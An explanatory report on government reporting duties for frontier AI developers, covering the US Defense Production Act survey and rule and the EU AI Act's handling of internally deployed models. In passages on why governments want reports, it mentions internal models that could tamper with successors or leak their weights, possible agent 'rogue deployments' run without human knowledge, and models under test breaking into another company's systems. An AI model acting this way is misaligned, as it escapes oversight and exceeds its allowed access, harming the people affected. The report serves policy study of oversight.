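# Mandatory government reporting of frontier AI training runs and internal deployments

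## What are developers asked to report, and why does internal deployment matter?

Since 2023, the United States, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each ordered, or tried to order, the companies that build the most capable AI models to report to a government about them. The duties apply to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more computation than a threshold set by law. The state laws put their heaviest duties on *large frontier developers*, which together with their affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

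Developers often use their newest models inside the company before releasing them, to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Some models are never released to customers at all. The most important question about the reporting laws is therefore whether any of the reports reveal how developers use their most capable systems internally, including who directs them and for what purposes.

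### Where in a model's life a report could fall due

The US developer Anthropic, for example, used its large language model Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before publishing the *System Card* (2026) that describes the model and its safety tests. According to the system card, early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. This worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely, to get some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. Outside groups, including some government organisations, also tested it. On 7 April, Anthropic published the system card and explained that it would not make the model generally available. A small number of partners got access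 for defensive cybersecurity work.

A government could ask for a report at any stage of a model's development or use. The earliest report would be a notice to an agency that a developer is training, or plans to train, a model above a certain size. The US government asked for this under a 2023 executive order, and the EU's AI Act has its own notification requirement. The agency learns from the notice that a model is coming and roughly how big it is, but not what it will be able to do, because the developer doesn't know that yet either.

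California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to submit a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The laws define "catastrophic risk" as a class of very large harms. The nearest European equivalent is the Model Report, a confidential document for the European Commission's AI Office. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, not at regular intervals.

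Developers must file incident reports only when something has gone wrong. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives California's deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on severity.

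Of these, the periodic report looks like the best fit for a model used internally, because a notice comes too early and an incident report comes only if something goes wrong. Kwon and Casper describe a further difficulty. A regulator can tie a reporting duty to a product's versions and launch dates, but a company can retrain an internal system a little every week and connect it to other systems along the way, with no obvious moment when a new report should be due. A fixed schedule avoids this problem, but it is slow. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to outside partners in six weeks, so under a quarterly schedule an agency could first read about such a model after partners already had it.

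### Training compute as the trigger

These rules usually identify the models they cover by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26.

A rule of thumb gives the total to within a reasonable margin:

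training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. Many large models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and only those active parameters count.

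Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

That is twelve times the European threshold and 20% over the one in the American state laws. Training the same model on 40 trillion tokens instead of 50 would probably not change it much, but would reduce the total to 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the state threshold and still far above the European one.

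A compute threshold appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate a training run's compute before it starts, from two numbers in its own plans, and an agency can roughly check the answer against the chips and weeks the run would take. More compute has generally produced more capable models. A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms. The obvious alternative is to test models directly for dangerous capabilities, but this can happen only after a model is built, and the company that builds it has an interest in the result.

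Still, training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and it misses a good deal. Developers can make a model more capable after training it. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but a developer can also give a finished model better tools, let it run code, or set many copies to work together, none of which adds to training compute. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model may inherit much of the large one's ability while staying well below the compute threshold.

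Computation at the time of use is the bigger gap in judging a model by its training compute. A model that computes for longer before answering can solve harder problems, and Charnock and colleagues note that this can raise its effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest. When OpenAI used an unreleased model on open problems in mathematics in 2026, most of the results took about three hours of heavy computation each, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The same model would have looked much weaker if limited to a few seconds.

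Developers also give their own staff unusually generous access to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at the prices outside customers pay, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count this use.

Training compute also doesn't show how a model is used. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations might be answering customer emails or designing its successor. A government can use compute to decide which companies to ask, but it has to learn everything else from their reports.

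### What counts as internal deployment

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words. Charnock and colleagues instead count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for *privileged tasks*, even if customers can use it too. Privileged tasks are those that shape the company's own AI research, development or infrastructure, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core systems.

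Mythos Preview shows why the definition of internal deployment matters. The model met both definitions from 24 February until the first partners received access, after which it no longer met the exclusive one. Yet Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which has the same date as the system card, describes the model as widely used within the company for research, model training and security, both with and without frequent human check-ins. A reporting duty based on the exclusive definition would end as soon as the developer gave one outside customer access, so Charnock and colleagues' definition is better for reporting.

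The exclusive definition does capture a real problem. Models that outsiders cannot access are the hardest to assess, and a thief who stole one would have a model that nobody outside the company had examined. Charnock and colleagues accept this and suggest treating such systems as a separate problem, under the name "unreleased models".

Kwon and Casper's own definition has a different gap, because every privileged task on their list is technical. They also discuss companies that use their best systems to plan business strategy or to analyse the private behaviour of their users. Using a model to plan the chief executive's political strategy would not clearly count as a privileged task. The state laws use the phrase "internal use", which on its face is not limited to technical tasks. It is therefore most useful to define internal deployment broadly, as running a model inside the company that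 built it, for that company's own work, whether or not outsiders can also use it.

### Models at work before release, or without it

Mythos Preview was not unusual. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

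OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a daily log of AI news, quoted OpenAI on 1 August as crediting "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". Customers got GPT-6 Astra in September.

By then OpenAI had a more capable system internally. On 8 September it published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a proof about the equations of fluid motion that it attributed to an internal system. The company described that system as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and said the effort began on 1 September. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* followed on 6 October with more manuscripts from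 the same "internal frontier model". Free Press Journal reported that there were 722, produced in an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. At that point OpenAI was working towards a release but had given no date.

The public learned about this model because OpenAI wanted to publish theorems, and the company also decides how much to disclose. On 26 October it announced that its AI had proved a result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. If the company had used the same computing power for something less flattering, outsiders might not have heard about it.

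### Why a government would want to know

When a model is released, users complain about it, researchers probe it, and journalists write about what they find. Kwon and Casper argue that internal models get no such outside scrutiny, so regulators know only what the company chooses to tell them. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must file trial protocols before testing drugs on people.

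The most familiar reason to want more reporting is the risk of accidents and theft. In-house models often run with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Staff may use a "helpful-only" variant that complies with any request, and an internal system may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs, which customers' chatbots cannot do. A model with such access could tamper with its successors or leak its own parameters, and outsiders have a strong incentive to steal it.

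Evidence from 2026 supports the worry about accidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its existing tests had not caught, and later restored limited access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion of the four-company exercise, which is that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* concedes that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve.

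Even if nothing goes wrong, internal deployment also matters because companies can use AI to automate AI research. If AI systems speed up the development of better ones, the pace of progress depends on work that outsiders can't see, and governments may have less time to prepare than they would expect from public products. Stix and colleagues add that the leading company could use its lead to get further ahead, and might then prefer to keep its best systems to itself.

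OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The results vary a lot by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI made these measurements itself and published them voluntarily, but it argues in the same document that developers should be required to report such indicators publicly.

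This information is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that revealing how a company divides its computing power could alert rivals to a new training run, and that news of a large shift towards internal use might push competitors to hurry. That seems a good reason to let companies file some of the information confidentially, but not to let them withhold it from the government.

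The last reason, which gets the least attention, is deliberate misuse. Unlike in an accident, the model does exactly what it is told, but by someone who should not be giving the orders or who gives them for private ends. Kwon and Casper note that an employee with the right permissions could redirect an internal system towards harmful goals. Stix and colleagues describe a company, or a few people within it, building up power unnoticed until democratic institutions can no longer check it. That scenario is speculative, and nobody has reported a case, but it requires very little to go wrong technically. Tests for disobedience or deception would not detect the misuse, since the model is obeying, and there may be no malfunction to trigger an incident report. An agency would find out only if the developer had to report who was using the system and what they were using it for.

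## What did the United States collect under the Defense Production Act, and what remains of it?

The US reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most capable models to report to the government. A federal agency generally needs authority from Congress to compel a company to answer questions. Biden relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute meant to keep American industry ready to support the armed forces.

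### The power to survey industry

Congress originally put seven sets of powers in the Act, including wage and price controls, and let four of them expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain. Title I lets the president make companies put government contracts ahead of other work. Title III lets the president expand production with loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers.

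One of those other powers, section 705, allows the president to demand information. He can require reports, inspect a company's books and premises, and take sworn testimony whenever he considers this necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. Section 705 expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier order, Executive Order 13603, delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

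The government has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a typical survey covers one defence-related industry, lasts a limited time and ends in a long assessment document. BIS did one on artificial intelligence in 1994. Biden's order was new in that it called for AI developers to provide information on an ongoing basis.

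### What developers had to report

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer added safeguards before giving it to users.

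BIS later drafted a regulation to carry out the order, and its text in the Federal Register (2024) restates what the developers of these models had to report:

- ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing or producing such a model, and how the company secures the training process against sophisticated threats
- who owns and who possesses the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the company protects them
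- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour and other flaws, and what the company has done to make the model safer

BIS's list also has a catch-all category for other information about safety and reliability, or about activities and risks that raise national security concerns. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they built no models.

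The order set interim thresholds, which the Commerce Department was supposed to update as the technology changed. For most models the threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute, the figure that California and New York later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second.

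The cluster threshold roughly matches the main model threshold. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a developer might get 40% of the theoretical maximum. A cluster exactly at the threshold would then need:

10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

Anyone who owned such a cluster could therefore train a reportable model in about a month. The same cluster would reach the much lower biological threshold in about 42 minutes. Few companies could have afforded the roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needed to build a cluster this size in 2023. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second in the usual 16-bit arithmetic.

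### The survey of January 2024

BIS started collecting information before it had written a regulation. On 26 January 2024, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.

Very little is public about the results. The Federal Register notice of the draft regulation gives the survey's date and confirms that BIS collected information covered by section 4.2(a) of the order. It doesn't name the companies, give their number or describe their answers. Bullock adds only that BIS selected the recipients and that the survey was a one-off. BIS does not appear to have published any results since.

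Section 705 of the Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing confidential information collected under that section unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. Companies could therefore answer candidly without informing their competitors, but outsiders can't tell whether the answers were complete or whether anyone in government used them.

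The notice contains one estimate that the survey might have informed, which is that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. BIS didn't explain the range, though it had issued a mandatory survey more than seven months earlier and could presumably have been more exact. For its statement that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", BIS cited a public blog post by the research group Epoch AI, not its own survey. It may have been cautious about revealing confidential answers. Either way, the survey seems to have reached companies when hardly any model was large enough to trigger a report.

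### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024 BIS published a proposed rule that would have turned the one-off survey into a regular reporting requirement. The public had until 11 October to comment.

A company that plans in March to start a training run of more than 10^26 operations in August would have to email BIS a notice by 15 April, covering every reportable activity planned for the six months to 15 October. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The company would have 14 days to correct any incomplete answer. If BIS asked for clarification, the company would have seven days to respond but could request more time. The next notice would be due on 15 July, with others every three months after that.

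Because notices were quarterly and covered the next six months, most training runs would have appeared in two notices before they began. A company that moved quickly could still start a run before reporting it. If it decided on a run in late April and began training in early July, its first notice about the run would be due on 15 July.

After training stopped, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. BIS defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The rule would have covered individuals as well as the foreign branches of American companies. BIS also planned a separate survey for biological models.

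BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. If there were 15 respondents, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one person's full-time work. That is a very small burden for companies that spend huge sums on a single training run.

Bullock describes the notice itself as little more than an email every few months. The questions mattered more, because BIS could choose them and companies had to answer. He contrasts this with the developers' earlier voluntary commitments, which let each company decide what safety information to share and when. Under the proposed rule, a company that refused to answer could have faced civil and criminal penalties.

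### Would any of this have shown internal use?

The heading on training seems the most likely to have captured internal use. It covered activities related to "training, developing, or producing" a model, and developers now use finished models for that work. If an existing model wrote the training code or generated the training data for its successor, a company could reasonably have mentioned this in its answer. But it could also have described the size, schedule and security of the new run without mentioning which tools its engineers used. The heading would not have covered a model used for business planning or to analyse customers.

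The heading on weights is relevant to who controls a model because it is about people. A good answer would have shown BIS who could copy the weights and what stopped everyone else from doing so, but not who was giving the model instructions. Staff don't need the weights to use a model. They send it instructions through an internal tool, as customers do through a website, so a chief executive could direct thousands of copies without having access to the files.

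Red-team results would have been valuable because they covered any model a company had developed, whether or not it planned a release. If an unreleased system like the one OpenAI used for mathematics in 2026 met the definition, officials could have learned about its dangerous capabilities while the public knew nothing of it. BIS wanted results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These tests measure what a model can do when someone tries to make it misbehave, so they wouldn't have told officials what employees ordinarily used it for.

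The reports on clusters would have let officials roughly estimate how much computing a company's reported training runs left unexplained. Over a 91-day quarter, a cluster at the threshold running at 40% could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If its owner reported a single training run of 10^26 operations for that quarter, about two-thirds of those operations would be unaccounted for. An official would then have had reason to ask what the rest of the computing was used for, since the report would not have shown whether it went to serving customers, small experiments or internal work.

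None of the named items required a developer to say how it used a finished model internally, but BIS's follow-up questions could have. The proposed rule required those questions to address the listed topics but said they "may not be limited to" them, and the catch-all heading already covered activities that raised national security concerns. BIS could have asked a company to list the internal uses of its best model, the teams with access, and the people who could approve a new use. No other federal reporting duty required this information at the time.

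BIS could ask a company questions only after a notice, and only a large training run or a new cluster triggered one. A company that had finished training and was only using its model would have had nothing to report. In practice, the leading developers train so often that BIS would probably have received a notice from each of them most quarters. But the rule applied the threshold to each run, so a company that improved an internal system through many small updates, each below 10^26 operations, could have avoided triggering a notice.

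The reporting schedule would also have been awkward. Suppose the rule had been in force in early 2026 and Anthropic's training run for Claude Mythos Preview had exceeded the threshold. If training was still under way on 15 January, Anthropic would have had to list the run in a notice by that date at the latest. If BIS had sent its questions immediately, answers would have arrived by mid-February, shortly before wide internal use began on 24 February. BIS could have learned about Anthropic's plans for the model, but only if it had asked about them in January. The next notice would have been due on 15 April, eight days after Anthropic published the system card.

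### Did the Act allow it?

Prominent Republican politicians argued in the months after the order that Biden had no power to do this. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, made the argument at greater length in its comment on the proposed rule. It regards the Defense Production Act as an emergency statute, which presidents should not use outside an emergency for purposes with no direct connection to defence production, such as supervising a civilian industry.

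George H. W. Bush raised a similar objection when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, complaining that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data from American companies would intrude on their owners and workers. Bullock also cites a 2021 paper by Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who predicted that using section 705 to question AI companies would be controversial but thought that the section was clearly written and the authority strong.

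Bullock agrees with Baker about the law. Section 705 lets the president decide what information is necessary or appropriate, and nothing in the Act limits surveys to a single round. Congress has also expanded the definition of "national defense" over the years to include homeland security, energy production and critical infrastructure. Bullock points out that presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes that have little to do with weapons, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and blocking Chinese acquisitions of American semiconductor companies.

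The argument from the text of section 705 is stronger than the argument from precedent, because a court would start with the wording, and it is hard to find a time limit there. The gas supplies and the blocked acquisitions support a broad reading of "national defense", but neither involved a standing duty to report, so they don't support an indefinite survey, which was new.

The harder requirement is that the information must serve the administration of the Act. BIS argued at length that manufacturers will build these models into military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software, so the government must know which companies can supply them. BIS said the government must also know whether the models are reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and secure enough that an enemy couldn't disable or manipulate them. Since adversaries may use similar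 models, it also needs to know about dangerous capabilities to prepare for them.

This reasoning would support some questions about internal use better than others. How staff use a model clearly affects its security if the model can change the company's own code or move its own weights. An executive's use of the model to plan a lobbying campaign has a much weaker connection to the defence industry, and a company would have had a reasonable argument for refusing to answer questions about it. BIS's authority was therefore probably weakest on the misuse of a model by the people in charge of it.

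No court decided any of this. Bullock thought that a lawsuit would probably have to come from a developer covered by the rule, and none of the covered developers that commented objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked BIS to require notices every six months instead of every three, allow more time to answer its questions, adjust some definitions and handle the answers securely. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and effective AI remained available.

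OpenAI's request would have removed much of what made the rule useful for learning about internal deployment. Officials writing a standard form have to anticipate what they will want to know, and in 2024 few people would have thought to ask how many AI agents each researcher was running. BIS could have added that question later if it had remained free to ask new ones.

### The revocation, and what is left

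In October 2024 Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule soon, unless the next administration scrapped it. Donald Trump won the election the following month. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, he revoked Executive Order 14110, which had been in force for less than 15 months.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule in 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, but it never took effect. A regulatory tracker lists it only as a proposal, with no effective date and no final rule. Whether or not BIS formally withdrew it, a proposed rule binds nobody, and the order it was meant to carry out has been revoked. American developers have had no duty under section 4.2 of that order since the revocation.

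Section 705 outlasted Biden's order because the order used an existing power. But most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, as it has at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few exempt provisions, and section 705 is not among them.

Recent renewals have been short. The Act lapsed in October 2025, and in November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026. In December Congress extended it to 30 September 2026 through the annual defence authorisation act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The latest extension, a single sentence in the government funding bill H.R. 6500, moves the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September,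 according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

In mid-November 2026, the power was still in force, with less than a month to run. The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring provisions to 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Congress could again attach an extension to the annual defence act, but on 17 November Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that bill's future as uncertain and politically complicated. Congress could also pass another short extension in a funding bill.

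While the Act remains in force, BIS could probably send AI developers another survey without a new law or a new executive order on AI. The bureau's authority came through Executive Order 13603, which predates Biden's AI order and which the Congressional Research Service still treated as current in August 2026. BIS also had standing approval for the paperwork of its industry surveys, and in 2024 it judged that this approval covered the AI questions. A permanent quarterly reporting requirement would take longer to bring back, because BIS would have to repeat the rulemaking process.

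BIS also still carries out surveys. Newsroom America published an announcement on 16 November 2026 that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturing entities about obstacles to additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. A survey of the handful of companies that build frontier models would be much smaller, and it could ask directly what they use those models for and who gives the models instructions. BIS can use section 705 to compel answers only while the Act is in force, and the Act will lapse again on 11 December unless Congress renews it.

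## What must developers tell the European Commission, and does it cover models kept in-house?

American developers have had no federal duty to report on their models since January 2025, but those that offer models in the EU have duties under its AI Act, which began to apply to general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2025. The Act covers any company that puts such a model on the EU market, and a company based outside the EU must first appoint a representative there. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies and gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. It left the duties on general-purpose models in force, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

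### The compute threshold and the notification

Under European Commission guidance, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. This is a rule of thumb, with exceptions in both directions.

Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of outside experts. It could do this for a model whose abilities come from using a lot of computation when it answers.

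Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold or when it becomes known that the model will meet it. The notification is due without delay, and within two weeks at the latest.

The second trigger makes the notice due much earlier, because a developer can normally estimate the total compute before training begins. Suppose a company decides on 1 March to start a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations on 1 April. It already knows that the model will pass the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March.

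If only the first trigger existed, the Commission would hear about the model well into its training. A cluster just large enough to be reportable under the proposed American rule, again running at 40% of its capacity, would pass 10^25 operations in about three days. The company would then have two weeks to notify the Commission, so the deadline would fall around day 17 of a run lasting about 35 days.

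A developer can use the notification to argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, for example because it is less capable than its size suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties for systemic-risk models stop applying once it informs the developer. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

The same guidance describes the notification as concerning models "to be placed on the EU market". A company training a very large model it does not plan to sell could conclude from this that it has nothing to notify. Whether that is right depends on the Act's scope, which is disputed.

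### What developers keep on file, and what they send

Most of the remaining duties require a developer to write things down but not to send them to the government. Under Article 53, which applies to all general-purpose models, the developer must prepare and update technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The AI Office receives this documentation only if it asks. The developer must also inform businesses that build products on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

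A company could fully complete this documentation without mentioning how its own staff use the model, because most of it covers how the company built the model.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing or using the model
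- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse

The duty to assess risks from "use" seems to cover internal deployment, at least for a model that is on the market. If a company lets a model modify the code that trains its successor, that is a use whose risks the company should assess. Article 55 doesn't by itself require the company to send the assessment to the Commission, but companies that have signed the Code of Practice have promised to send it.

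### The Code of Practice and its Model Report

Independent experts wrote the Code to give developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. It came out on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant for developers of models with systemic risk. The published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

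For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance with the Act.

Signatories to the safety chapter send the AI Office a confidential Model Report, which, as Kwon and Casper observed, is tied to putting the model on the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum for Apollo Research, quotes the parts about internal use. Under Measure 7.1, the report covers how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including to develop, oversee and evaluate models. The Code's glossary defines use to include use by the signatory itself, so a company must cover its own use as well as its customers'.

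Under Measure 7.1, the company should also describe the versions of the model that it sells or uses, and how their safeguards and risks differ. If staff work with a "helpful-only" variant, the company should list it alongside the safer version that it sells.

Measure 7.3 calls for a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. A Model Report on a released model could therefore reveal an unreleased one. For example, if OpenAI had planned to use the internal system behind its 2026 mathematics results to improve GPT-6 Astra, a Model Report on Astra should have mentioned this kind of help, though perhaps not in much detail.

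Measure 7.1 covers internal use more directly than any heading in the proposed American rule did, but it calls for only a description, which can be very short. A company might write that its researchers use the model to write code, run experiments and check the outputs of other models. That would cover the model's use in developing and overseeing other models without identifying the teams involved, the number of copies running or the person who approves new uses. Anthropic has already published about this much detail in its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview. The measure's wording is broad enough to include a chief executive's use of the model for political planning, but all its examples are technical, and a company could easily leave such a use out.

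The Model Report can also arrive after internal use has begun. If one of the first outside partners to use Mythos Preview was in the EU, a Report tied to that access would have described six weeks of internal use that had already happened. The Code, as ordinarily read, would have required no Report if Anthropic had used the model only internally.

Besides reporting, signatories of the Code have committed to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and to continue developing, selling or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as one source of systemic risk. A signatory should therefore test for this ability before relying on a covered model to do research, even if it writes little about the results.

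Developers that haven't signed the Code of Practice still have all the duties in Articles 52, 53 and 55 of the AI Act. They must explain to the Commission how they comply by other means, and the Commission decides whether those means are adequate. They don't have to submit a Model Report as such, so the Commission may have to ask them specifically about internal use. A company that wanted to disclose as little as possible about internal use would therefore have a reason not to sign.

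### The dispute over scope

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, making it a practical question whether the Act covers models that nobody outside the company can use. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. She argues that companies cannot assume models they keep in-house fall outside the Act.

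The difficulty starts with the Act's distinction between AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model together with the software that lets people use it or lets it act. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems in the EU, but for general-purpose models it lists only placing on the market.

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.

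Under Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, a developer's duties begin when it places a model on the market. A model also counts as placed on the market if the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts models used purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

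Pistillo argues that these provisions together cover most internal deployment. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system for the company's own use in the EU. A developer that gives its European staff an internal coding agent seems to do this, since the definition of an AI system doesn't depend on whether its users are customers or employees. To make a frontier model useful, staff connect it to tools, code and computing resources, which makes it part of an AI system. When the company puts that system into service, Recital 97 treats the model inside it as placed on the market, so the duties on models apply.

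He also considers a more direct argument that using a model in one's own business could itself count as placing it on the market. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, and EU product guidance interprets commercial activity broadly. Pistillo doubts this reading because it would leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

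To support this, he cites Commission guidelines that list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. The Commission's own summary is narrower, covering only internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that helps run a commercial chatbot might qualify, but one that an executive uses to draft strategy papers probably wouldn't.

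Pistillo reads both exemptions narrowly. The research exemption requires a single purpose, so a model that both runs experiments and writes code for the company's products wouldn't qualify. The preamble also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law to separate the two. That law treats experiments as scientific if they take place under controlled conditions and use less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it has a separate category for developing a product or improving its manufacture. By analogy, a small model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be exempt, but a model used to develop its commercial successor would not.

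The analogy is only partly convincing, as Pistillo recognises. Thousands of people work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and it is still scientific, so a project's size is a poor test of whether it is science. Its purpose is a better test, but a discovery about how models learn can start as basic science and become part of a commercial product within a year. Even so, much of developers' current work with their internal models, such as writing training code and monitoring training runs, looks like product development.

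Pistillo reads the Article 2(8) exemption as ending when the company first deploys the model in any form, including internally. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview would fall before that point and the six weeks of staff use after it.

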